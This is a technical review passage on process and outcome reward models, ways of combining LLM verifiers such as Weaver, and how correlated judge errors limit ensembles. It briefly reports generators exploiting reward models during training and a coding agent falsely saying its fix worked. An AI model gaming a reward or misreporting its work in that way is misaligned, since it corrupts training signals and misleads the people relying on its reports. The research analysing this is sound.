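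### Step advantages aligned with the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, give each part of a solution its own advantage. They split a solution at five points where the generator was most uncertain about the next token, and a PRM scores each segment between 0 and 1. The advantage of every token in segment $j$ of solution $i$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - 0.5}{0.289} + \left(r_i - \bar r\right)$$

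where $s_{ij}$ is the segment's score and $\bar r$ is the average answer reward in the group. The number 0.289 is the standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose two of eight solutions are right. A segment with a score of 0.9 gets an advantage of 2.13 in a right solution and 1.13 in a wrong one. A segment with a score of 0.2 gets −0.29 and −1.29. Training can therefore favour a good step in a failed solution and discourage a bad step in a successful one. It can also learn when every solution fails, but then it depends entirely on the PRM.

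On 500 MATH problems, PRPO scored 64.4 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 72.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 61.2 and 69.8 per cent for GRPO. These gains amount to 16 and 11 problems. Adding the average PRM score to the answer reward gave 64.0 and 71.0 per cent, so the separate advantages added only two and five problems. The same kind of blending reduced accuracy in the PROF study, which used the same PRM. One possible reason for the difference is that Ding and colleagues stopped training early, which left the generator less time to exploit the PRM.

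PRPO also depends heavily on where it splits the solutions. With segments of equal length, the smaller generator's accuracy fell to 29.8 per cent, less than half of what GRPO achieved without a PRM. The PRM increased the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, even with eight additional processors to run it. A comparison at equal compute would have given GRPO more training steps or more samples.

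Agrawal and colleagues limit the PRM's influence by using its scores only when every solution fails. This raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 24.8 to 27.8 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. They report improvements of about 20 and 12 per cent, but these are averages of relative gains, which small benchmarks can dominate. For the larger model, solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a gain of 50 per cent.

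### The case for rewarding answers alone

The best-known argument against PRMs in training comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for a right answer and the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and majority voting raised it further to 86.7 per cent. The model learned to check its own work and try other approaches, although no reward targeted these habits.

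DeepSeek left out both outcome and process reward models because generators learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, reports that DeepSeek said it also abandoned PRMs because a single step is hard to define in general reasoning and an intermediate step is hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

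Other research supports the concern about exploitation. Ding and colleagues found that training on step advantages alone led to short, meaningless outputs, and *Stop Summation* (2025) reports similar failures and adds answer rewards to fix them. All of the successful methods above keep an answer-based reward for this reason.

DeepSeek's gain of 62 points is far larger than any gain from step scores reported here, but it compares a model before and after training, while the other studies compared two ways of training the same model. The result shows that large gains in accuracy don't require PRMs, though a PRM might still have added to the gain. A right answer also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

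To correct this, DeepSeek gave the next model, DeepSeek-R1, a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted for better readability. A developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake may also have to accept some loss of performance.

### Steps that rules can check

The language reward needed no learned model, because a program can count words. In some fields, a program can also check the content of the reasoning. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, meaning the risk that a study's methods distorted its results. Published guidelines define the criteria and how they lead to a final rating, so fixed rules can check each intermediate decision. Rewarding these decisions gave F1 scores up to 6.5 per cent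 higher than rewarding the final rating alone, and the decisions agreed with the final ratings much more often.

Fixed rules avoid the errors of a learned PRM, but they check only what can be written as a rule. For example, a model might misread the passage describing how a trial was randomised and still conclude correctly that it was done properly. A single step, like a final answer, can therefore be right even when the reasoning behind it is unsound. Formal proofs are an exception, because a proof checker verifies every inference. Once a proof passes, a PRM adds no information about whether it is valid.

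## Ways of combining several verifiers

To combine several verifiers, a developer needs a rule that turns their scores for a candidate into one number. The table lists the main rules, where $s_k$ is the score that verifier $k$ of $m$ gives a candidate and $z_k$ is that score converted to a common scale. "Labels" here means solutions already known to be right or wrong.

| Rule | Combined score | Data needed | Typical failure |
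|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised average | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_k z_k$ | scores only | weak verifiers count as much as strong ones |
| Best single verifier | $s_{k^*}$ | labels to find $k^*$ | ignores all the other scores |
| Logistic regression | $\sigma\left(b+\sum_k w_k s_k\right)$ | labels on many problems | fits noise when labels are few |
| Naive Bayes | $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_k \log\frac{P(s_k \mid Y=1)}{P(s_k \mid Y=0)}$ | labels, or a substitute for them | counts shared evidence twice |
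| Minimum | $\min_k z_k$ | scores only | one mistaken low score sinks a good candidate |
| Mean minus a penalty | $\bar z-\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(z)$ | scores and a value for $\lambda$ | the choice of $\lambda$ can decide the winner |
| Averaged parameters | score of a model with $\bar\theta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_k\theta_k$ | reward models with a common origin | breaks down for unrelated models |
| Routing | $s_{k(x)}$, with $k$ chosen for problem $x$ | labels for each type of problem | wrong routes, and few labels per type |

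### Averages and vetoes

A reward model may output any number, such as −7 or 12, while an LLM judge outputs 0 or 1. In a raw average, the reward model would decide almost everything. Min–max normalisation puts both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$z = \frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

One extreme score can squeeze all the others together, so some developers map the 5th and 95th percentiles to 0 and 1 instead of the minimum and maximum. A common scale still does not give verifiers equal influence. Suppose a PRM scores every candidate for a hard problem between 0.2 and 0.3 and every candidate for an easy one between 0.8 and 0.9, while an ORM uses the full range on each problem. The ORM's scores will then determine most of the selections. Normalising within each problem prevents this, but it also magnifies meaningless differences between nearly equal candidates.

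Taking the minimum score lets any single verifier reject a solution. If three verifiers score solution P at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and solution Q at 0.65 each, the average prefers P (0.70 against 0.65), while the minimum prefers Q (0.65 against 0.30). The penalised mean, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the standard deviation from the average, can prefer either. The standard deviation of P's scores is 0.28, so P wins if $\lambda$ is below about 0.18 and Q wins if it is higher. The right choice depends on whether the third verifier has found a real mistake in P. Developers mainly use the minimum and the penalised mean, the more conservative rules, when a generator trains against the scores and could exploit one verifier's errors.

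### Choosing and weighting with labels

The most useful data for comparing rules come from Weaver, a system for combining verifiers that a Stanford-led team published in June 2025 and revised in August 2026. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 solutions to each benchmark question, and the team had 33 open reward models and LLM judges to score the solutions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method selected a correct answer.

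| Selection method | Labels used | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | none | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | none | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Reward model ranked first on RewardBench | none | 78.2 | 49.7 | 77.0 |
| Average of RewardBench's top ten | none | 75.4 | 41.3 | 71.4 |
| Most accurate single reward model | all | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Average of the five most accurate reward models | all | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
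| Naive Bayes | 1% | 67.4 | 47.2 | 60.2 |
| Logistic regression | 1% | 70.5 | 55.9 | 72.1 |
| Weaver | 1% | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
| Oracle | all | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.0 |

On MATH, the most accurate single reward model beat Weaver, and it beat the leaderboard's top model by 16 points. One good verifier can therefore be enough, but a public ranking is a poor way to find it. A developer would have to label some problems and measure each verifier's accuracy on them. With 100 problems, the standard error is 4 points for a verifier that selects correctly 80 per cent of the time, so the verifier that scores highest out of 33 will often have done so by chance.

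How well a plain average performs also depends on which verifiers it includes. Averaging RewardBench's top ten did worse on all three benchmarks than using the top model alone, while averaging the five that were most accurate on these questions did better than using the best of those five alone.

Logistic regression and naive Bayes both learn weights from labels. The regression fits all the weights together, so it can give a weight of zero to a verifier that only copies another. Naive Bayes fits each verifier separately, so it cannot discount the copy. With 1 per cent of the MATH labels, which covers five of the 500 problems and 500 solutions to them, both methods did worse than taking the first solution. Five problems are far too few to set weights for 33 verifiers. With 20 per cent of the labels on GPQA, the regression reached 69.8 per cent and naive Bayes 57.6 per cent.

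Weights fitted with full labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. These weights were tested on the same questions used to fit them, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to the gain a developer should expect.

### Averaged parameters and routing

Averaging scores requires running every verifier. If several reward models have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained model, a developer can instead average their parameters and run a single model. This rarely works for models with different origins, because the same parameter has a different role in each. Parameter averaging also cannot include a test suite or a judge from another model family. Because the models suitable for it share an origin, they are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

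Routing uses a different verifier, or different weights, for each type of problem. This can help because the best verifier overall may not be the best at maths, as the RewardBench 2 results showed. However, routing leaves less data for each fit. When the Weaver team grouped questions by difficulty and fitted each group separately, average accuracy fell from 85.8 per cent with one group to 79.3 per cent with five. With a weaker generator and smaller verifiers, grouping and tuned thresholds together raised accuracy from 70.0 to 74.8 per cent. Both experiments measured difficulty by the true share of correct solutions, which a developer would not know in advance.

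### How Weaver infers accuracy from agreement

Weaver is a form of naive Bayes that replaces most of the labels with agreement between verifiers. It first normalises the scores and turns each one into a vote, "correct" or "incorrect", using a threshold set from labels on about 1 per cent of the questions. This conversion discards some information. In a separate comparison on five benchmarks, logistic regression did 3 to 6 points better with the original scores than with votes.

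Weaver then drops verifiers that approve nearly everything or nearly nothing, taking into account how common correct solutions are. Dropping both kinds raised average accuracy from 79.4 to 85.2 per cent, and accuracy on GPQA from 52.0 to 72.7 per cent.

The next step estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, and the verifiers' errors are independent once correctness is known. Two verifiers with accuracies $p_j$ and $p_k$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

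$$q_{jk} = p_j p_k + (1-p_j)(1-p_k)$$

If $a_k = 2p_k - 1$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect verifier, this simplifies to

$$2q_{jk}-1 = a_j a_k$$

The left side needs no labels. With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose an LLM judge and a PRM agree on 70 per cent of solutions, the judge and an ORM on 62 per cent, and the PRM and the ORM on 57.5 per cent. The products are then 0.40, 0.24 and 0.15, and

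$$a_{\text{judge}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.24}{0.15}} = 0.8$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 for the PRM and 0.3 for the ORM. The accuracies are therefore 90, 75 and 65 per cent.

Bayes' rule turns these accuracies into weights. Half the solutions are correct, so the odds that a solution is correct start at 1. Approval by the judge multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10, or 9, approval by the PRM by 3, and approval by the ORM by 1.86. A rejection divides the odds by the same verifier's number.

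| Solution | Judge | PRM | ORM | Share of approvals | Odds | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | approve | reject | reject | 33% | 9 / (3 × 1.86) = 1.62 | 62% |
| Q | reject | approve | approve | 67% | (3 × 1.86) / 9 = 0.62 | 38% |

A plain count of approvals selects Q, and Bayes' rule selects P.

The agreement rates would be the same if the three verifiers were right only 10, 25 and 35 per cent of the time. The method must therefore assume that most verifiers are better than chance, which is another reason to remove the weak ones. It also assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, because two that make the same mistakes will agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

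Real verifiers are often more accurate on right solutions than on wrong ones, or the reverse, so Weaver estimates two accuracies for each. It takes the share of correct solutions, $\pi$, from the small labelled set. With 33 verifiers there are up to 528 pairs, and Weaver searches for the accuracies that best reproduce all their votes together. It then selects the solution with the highest probability of being correct:

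$$P(Y=1 \mid s_1,\dots,s_m) = \frac{\pi\prod_k P(s_k \mid Y=1)}{\pi\prod_k P(s_k \mid Y=1)+(1-\pi)\prod_k P(s_k \mid Y=0)}$$

### What the weights contribute

Across four benchmarks (the three in the table and college-level MMLU questions), Weaver averaged 87.7 per cent, compared with 72.2 for majority voting. An oracle would have reached 91.9, so Weaver closed about 79 per cent of the gap between majority voting and the oracle. With a generator of 8 billion parameters and verifiers no larger, Weaver raised accuracy from 57.2 to 70.0 per cent. This closed only 32 per cent of the gap, because the oracle would have reached 97.4.

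Most of the gain over voting seems to come from having good verifiers rather than from weighting them. In one comparison in the Weaver paper, Weaver beat plain averages of all the verifiers or of the five most accurate by 2.4 to 10.1 points. In another, a plain average scored 85.3 per cent across the four benchmarks and Weaver scored 87.9. Weighting added 7 points on GPQA in this second comparison and nothing on the MMLU questions.

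The number of labels that Weaver needs is also uncertain. In one experiment, it averaged 84.5 per cent with 1 per cent of the labels and 87.5 per cent with 5 per cent, but in another it reached 87.5 per cent with 1 per cent of the labels. A fixed threshold of 0.5, which needs no labels, gave 79.0 per cent.

Weaver estimates its weights from unlabelled solutions to the test questions, plus labels for about 1 per cent of those questions. Because the weights are fitted anew for each benchmark, the results do not show that weights estimated on one benchmark would work on another.

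The verifiers include four PRMs: Alibaba's two Qwen PRMs and both versions of EurusPRM. The team compared reward models with LLM judges but did not separate the PRMs from the other reward models, so the results don't show whether step scores contributed to the gains. Adding different verifiers helped more than reusing the same one. Averaging the five most accurate reward models gave 87.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while using five scores from the best one, each from a different prompt, gave 82.5 per cent.

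### Distilling an ensemble into one small model

Running all the verifiers on 100 solutions took about 35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). To reduce this, the team used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger system. They trained ModernBERT-Large, which has about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's probability from the question and one solution. The small model kept 98.2 per cent of Weaver's performance and added only 0.57 per cent to the compute used to generate the solutions.

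That result required training on 80 per cent of the data from each benchmark. When trained on 5 per cent, the small model averaged 68.4 per cent, the same as taking the first solution. It is also unclear whether the 80:20 split was by question. If solutions to the same question were in both parts, the small model could have learned which final answers Weaver scored highly instead of how to assess new ones. As it stands, the experiment shows that a small model can reproduce an ensemble's scores using little compute on data similar to its training data.

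### Adding up many narrow checks

Weaver's judges assess whether a whole solution is correct. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, instead prompted models to check particular aspects, such as the mathematics, the logic or the unit conversions. Some checks gave a direct verdict, and others went through the solution step by step or looked for edge cases. If $b_v(y)$ is 1 when check $v$ approves solution $y$ and 0 otherwise, the combined score for a set of checks $\mathcal{M}$ is

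$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{M}} b_v(y)$$

The rule needs no training or calibration, but it gives an irrelevant check as much weight as a useful one. In one example, three of five checks rejected a wrong solution. One of the two that approved it tested only for unit conversion errors, although the problem had no units.

The team wrote 20 checks for two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For each field, they used 64 to 100 labelled questions to choose the subset that worked best, but not to weight the checks. Keeping all 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across eight comparisons.

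With 16 candidates per question, the sum of approvals beat a majority vote in 25 of 32 combinations of generator and benchmark and lost in six. Against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, it won in 21 and lost in six. The gains were largest for weak generators. Mistral-7B reached 36.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 25.7 per cent for the vote, but much stronger models checked its answers. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight generators, the sum of approvals never beat the vote on any of the four benchmarks.

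The source of the checks seems to matter as much as their number. When Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each checked only their own solutions, summing the approvals beat a vote by just 0.4 points on average, compared with about 1.8 points when both models supplied checks. The Weaver team's test fits this pattern. Llama 3.3 70B checked its own solutions, and the result was 71.6 per cent, slightly below the vote's 72.2.

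Lifshitz and colleagues also compared a varied set of checks with repeated runs of the best single check. The varied set scored 0.4 to 8 points higher in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, it scored 6 points lower, but that test had only 100 questions.

### Running tests and reading code

In software repair, verifiers can use different evidence. Some run tests on a proposed code change, called a patch. Others only read the patch, often with the record of how an AI agent produced it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that running tests may require a separate set-up for each problem and can give sparse results, while reading takes fewer resources but can reward style instead of working code.

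In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of verifier alone and together. Their agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A patch counted as working if it passed tests that the verifiers had no access to.

| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Verifier that reads the patch and the agent's record | 42.8% |
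| Verifier that runs tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 64.4% |

The combination solved about 36 more problems than the better verifier alone and closed 35 per cent of the remaining gap to the oracle. Because all the methods chose from the same patches, the gain is direct evidence that each verifier provides information that the other lacks.

The verifiers fail in different ways. For most problems, fewer than 20 per cent of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, so many patches tied. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The reading verifier gives continuous scores, which rarely tie, but it relies heavily on the agent's comments. Without the agent's record, its accuracy fell from 42.8 to 37.6 per cent. In one case it approved a failed attempt in which the agent had said its fix worked.

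The rule for combining them uses the number of generated tests passed, $s^{\text{test}}$, and a reading score between 0 and 1, $s^{\text{read}}$:

$$s = \begin{cases} s^{\text{test}} + s^{\text{read}} & \text{if } s^{\text{read}} \text{ is among the top } n \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A separate filter keeps only the patches that do best on the project's existing tests. Suppose patch P passes eight generated tests with a reading score of 0.55, Q passes eight with 0.90, and R passes nine with 0.20. If all three are in the top $n$ by reading score, R wins with 9.20. If R's low reading score excludes it, Q wins with 8.90. The reading score removes low-scoring patches and breaks ties, but among the remaining patches it cannot outweigh an extra passed test.

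Each part of this rule helped. Accuracy fell to 49.8 per cent without the top-$n$ limit and to 47.4 per cent with only the project's existing tests. Adding tests also improved accuracy more than adding patches. With 16 attempts, accuracy was 47.6 per cent. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4 per cent, while five more runs of the agent that writes tests raised it to 49.3 per cent.

Later work supports the value of running code. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) used the same kind of combination with a stronger agent and raised accuracy from 42.2 per cent with one attempt to 59.0 with 16. An oracle would have reached 71.0. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), using generated tests to choose patches raised accuracy from 48.0 to 60.4 per cent as the number of patches and tests grew from one to 40 each. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote over 40 patches, so the tests added information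 that agreement between patches did not.

A reading verifier may also capture some of the information that tests provide. The one in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a test report without running the code. Choosing among eight attempts, it raised accuracy from 55.0 to 68.2 per cent, while the reading verifier from *R2E-Gym* reached 59.4. The *SWE-World* verifier was more than twice as large, so its size may explain part of the difference. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that developers should judge such verifiers by classification accuracy and calibration, as well as by their ability to select among attempts. Calibration matters for rules such as naive Bayes that treat scores as probabilities, but matters little when a score only breaks ties.

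Reading long records takes many tokens. Han, Jin and colleagues (*LatentSift*, 2026) found that verifying 16 attempts by the DeepSWE agent took about 1.05 million tokens per problem, compared with 850,000 to generate them. They replaced the first reading with a filter based on the agent's internal activations, which the agent had already computed while writing. This cut verification tokens by 62 per cent. Accuracy was 60.1 per cent with the filter and 59.3 per cent without it, a difference of four problems.

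The same study is one of the few to test a PRM inside a combined system. Han and colleagues kept the tests but replaced the usual reading verifier, which is an outcome verifier, with AgentPRM, which scores an agent's individual steps. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points for the DeepSWE agent, stayed the same for the *R2E-Gym* agent and fell by 0.9 points for a third agent. The PRM could therefore replace the outcome verifier with little change in accuracy, but the comparison did not include a system that used both.

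## Shared errors and the limit they set on ensembles

Averaging an ensemble's scores can cancel errors that differ between verifiers, but not errors they all share. Correlation between their errors therefore limits how much averaging can help, however many verifiers the ensemble includes.

### The effective number of verifiers

Suppose $k$ verifiers score the same candidates, the error in each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\varphi$. The variance of the summed errors consists of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\varphi\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

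$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right]$$

An average of $n$ independent verifiers would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of verifiers is the value of $n$ that makes the two variances equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people from the same area tend to give similar answers. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches its upper limit of $1/\varphi$.

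| Verifiers | $\varphi = 0.1$ | $\varphi = 0.2$ | $\varphi = 0.391$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 33 | 7.86 | 4.46 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 5.00 | 2.56 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, $\varphi$ is the correlation between two verifiers' errors across items. If two verifiers are each wrong on 30 per cent of items and err independently, both are wrong on 9 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 17 per cent.

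The formula does not include the verifiers' accuracy. Two panels can have the same effective number even if one consists of much better verifiers.

### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which gave a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

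Kohli simulated each judge's votes separately to estimate what independent voting would achieve. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of errors, including how it changed with how much people disagreed. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
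| Majority vote of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Simulated independent votes | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The majority vote scored 7 to 22 points lower than it would have if the judges' errors were independent. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On that dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent votes.

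Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and 0.39 for the others, but each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking all nine judges to reason before answering also made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent.

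### Larger panels and better-chosen ones

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on items from the same three datasets. The effective number of judges was between 1.97 and 2.23, slightly lower than for Kohli's nine. For 32 judges, these values imply an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, so the larger pool's errors were also more correlated.

An effective number based only on right and wrong verdicts ignores which wrong label a judge chose. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent over three labels, a judge who chooses the second label and one who chooses the third are both wrong, but their votes affect the panel's result differently. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people who did. By this measure, the 32 judges reproduced the human shares about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8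 randomly drawn people would. This estimate is higher than the one based on verdicts.

Choosing judges carefully can help more than adding more of them. Li and colleagues evaluated every possible panel of five and seven judges on the three datasets and on a set of comments labelled for toxicity. In all eight comparisons, at least one panel had both higher accuracy and more varied errors than the panel of the most accurate judges. Replacing one or two members of that panel raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. However, the team chose and scored the panels on the same items, and one point is only ten items, so some of these gains are probably due to chance.

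### Why weighting helped so little

Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the judges' correlation and that no weighting scheme could overcome it. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on MNLI gives weights that range only from 0.64 to 0.72. The four most accurate judges together then have less weight than the five least accurate, so these weights can never overturn a majority of five. They can change the result only when the plain vote ties, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items.

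The Dawid–Skene method, like Weaver, infers each judge's accuracy from agreement among the judges, so shared errors can distort its estimates. On MNLI it did worse than the plain vote. Weights based on the error correlations did better on three datasets but worse on AlphaNLI.

Using only the best judge's verdicts did better than all three methods on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. On SNLI, it closed 46 per cent of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting. Finding the best judge requires labels, but so does weighting by accuracy. With enough labelled items, a regression on all nine verdicts could in principle do at least as well as the best judge, but Kohli did not test one. The results therefore show that several standard methods fail on this panel, but they do not show that every method must fail.

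Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, got a larger gain from accuracy weights with a more uneven panel of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The three judges assessed other models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. A majority vote was right 84.7 per cent of the time, and weighting by accuracy raised this to 88.1 per cent. The team then also reduced the weight of judges whose errors overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model being judged:

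$$w_m \propto q_m^{\kappa}\,\exp\left(-\eta_1 R_m - \eta_2 T_m\right)$$

Here $q_m$ is a judge's accuracy, $R_m$ its average dependence on the other judges and $T_m$ its dependence on the model being judged. The team set $\kappa$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ on 500 questions and tested the weights on 500 others. Accuracy rose to 88.2 per cent, 3.5 points above voting. The penalties for dependence contributed only 0.1 points of that gain, and the accuracy weights contributed the rest. With three judges there is little redundancy to remove, so the penalties might be more useful in a larger panel.

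### Shared errors or hard questions

Verifiers can fail on the same items just because those items are hard. Kohli attributes only 6.8 per cent of the 22-point gap on MNLI to shared difficulty, but measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, so the true share could be much larger.

Contested labels also inflate the correlation. When the "correct" label is doubtful, judges who reasonably choose another label are marked wrong together. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that their effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8. These labels were drawn separately, so their correlation, about 0.08 to 0.17, can only come from differences between items. The judges' correlations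 on the same datasets were two to five times as high.

Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. The effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, whose labels are less open to dispute. But none of these tests involved judging the steps of a solution, and none of the judges was a PRM, so the correlation between the errors of a PRM and an ORM that score the same maths solutions could be higher or lower.

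*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. According to Kohli, it found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on some benchmarks. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, independent models would do so 33 per cent of the time. Real questions often have one especially tempting wrong option, which would raise that figure.

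Kuai and colleagues tried to separate dependence from both difficulty and tempting options, using 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they measured a question's difficulty $d_t$ by the share of the other 16 models that failed it. They then estimated the probabilities $P_i(t)$ and $P_j(t)$ that models $i$ and $j$ would fail a question of that difficulty. Their index is the average number of joint failures beyond what independence predicts, with more weight on easy questions:

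$$\mathrm{BEI}_w(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-d_t)^w\,\big[F_i(t)\,F_j(t) - P_i(t)\,P_j(t)\big]$$

$F_i(t)$ is 1 if model $i$ fails question $t$ and 0 otherwise. If two models each have a 10 per cent chance of failing an easy question, and their failures are independent, they should fail about 1 per cent of such questions together. A joint failure rate of 4 per cent would suggest a shared weakness. A companion index measures how often two models pick the same wrong option, after allowing for that option's popularity among the other models.

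Using both indices, the team found significant dependence within and across families, including between recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team used biology and psychology questions to measure dependence, then had the three judges assess answers about law and business. A judge's approvals were more often wrong for models on which it was more dependent, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two indices. These correlations may partly reflect the models' ability, since approvals are also more often wrong for a model that makes more mistakes.

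On MATH the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. The correlation for joint failures was 0.44 with extra weight on easy questions ($w = 1$), but 0.03 without it. A developer using this index on a new task would therefore need to check the choice of $w$ on that task.

### Weaver's low correlations

Weaver's results seem to contradict the evidence that verifiers make the same mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) report that the average correlation between verifiers' scores was only 0.027 with their larger models and 0.031 with their smaller ones. They present this as a sign of diversity that supports combining the verifiers. If 0.027 were the correlation between the verifiers' errors rather than their scores, 33 verifiers would be equivalent to 17.6 independent ones.

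But a correlation between scores is not a correlation between errors. Two good verifiers should give similar scores, because both give high scores to correct solutions and low scores to wrong ones. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and each verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts that are equally accurate on right and wrong solutions. Let $a = 2p-1$, where $p$ is a verifier's accuracy. The correlation between the verdicts of verifiers $j$ and $k$ is then

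$$r_{jk} = a_j a_k + \varphi_{jk}\sqrt{(1-a_j^2)(1-a_k^2)}$$

The term $a_j a_k$ arises because both verifiers' verdicts correlate with the truth, and the rest comes from shared errors. If both are right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.36. With an error correlation of 0.391, the correlation between their verdicts rises to 0.61.

The formula also shows that a score correlation near zero can mean the verifiers are inaccurate. If two equally accurate verifiers had a verdict correlation of 0.027 and their errors were not negatively correlated, each would be right at most about 58 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss.

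Weaver's verifiers may have been stronger than the low figure suggests. Weaver may have calculated the correlations over all problems together, but a reward model trained on pairs of answers need not use the same scale for every problem, as the Bradley–Terry formula showed. Suppose 90 per cent of the variation in each verifier's scores comes from differences between problems, and these differences are unrelated across verifiers. A correlation of 0.3 between scores for the same problem would then appear as 0.03 overall. Positive and negative correlations may also have cancelled out in the average. The paper's plots show some strong dependencies between verifiers, which became weaker after the team converted the scores to votes and removed poor verifiers.

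The two studies also gave the verifiers different tasks. Kohli's judges had to label each item correctly, while Weaver's verifiers had to choose among 100 solutions to the same problem. If every verifier scores all solutions to a hard problem too high, many of their verdicts will be wrong on the same solutions. This raises the correlation between their errors, but it doesn't harm selection because the ranking of the solutions stays the same.

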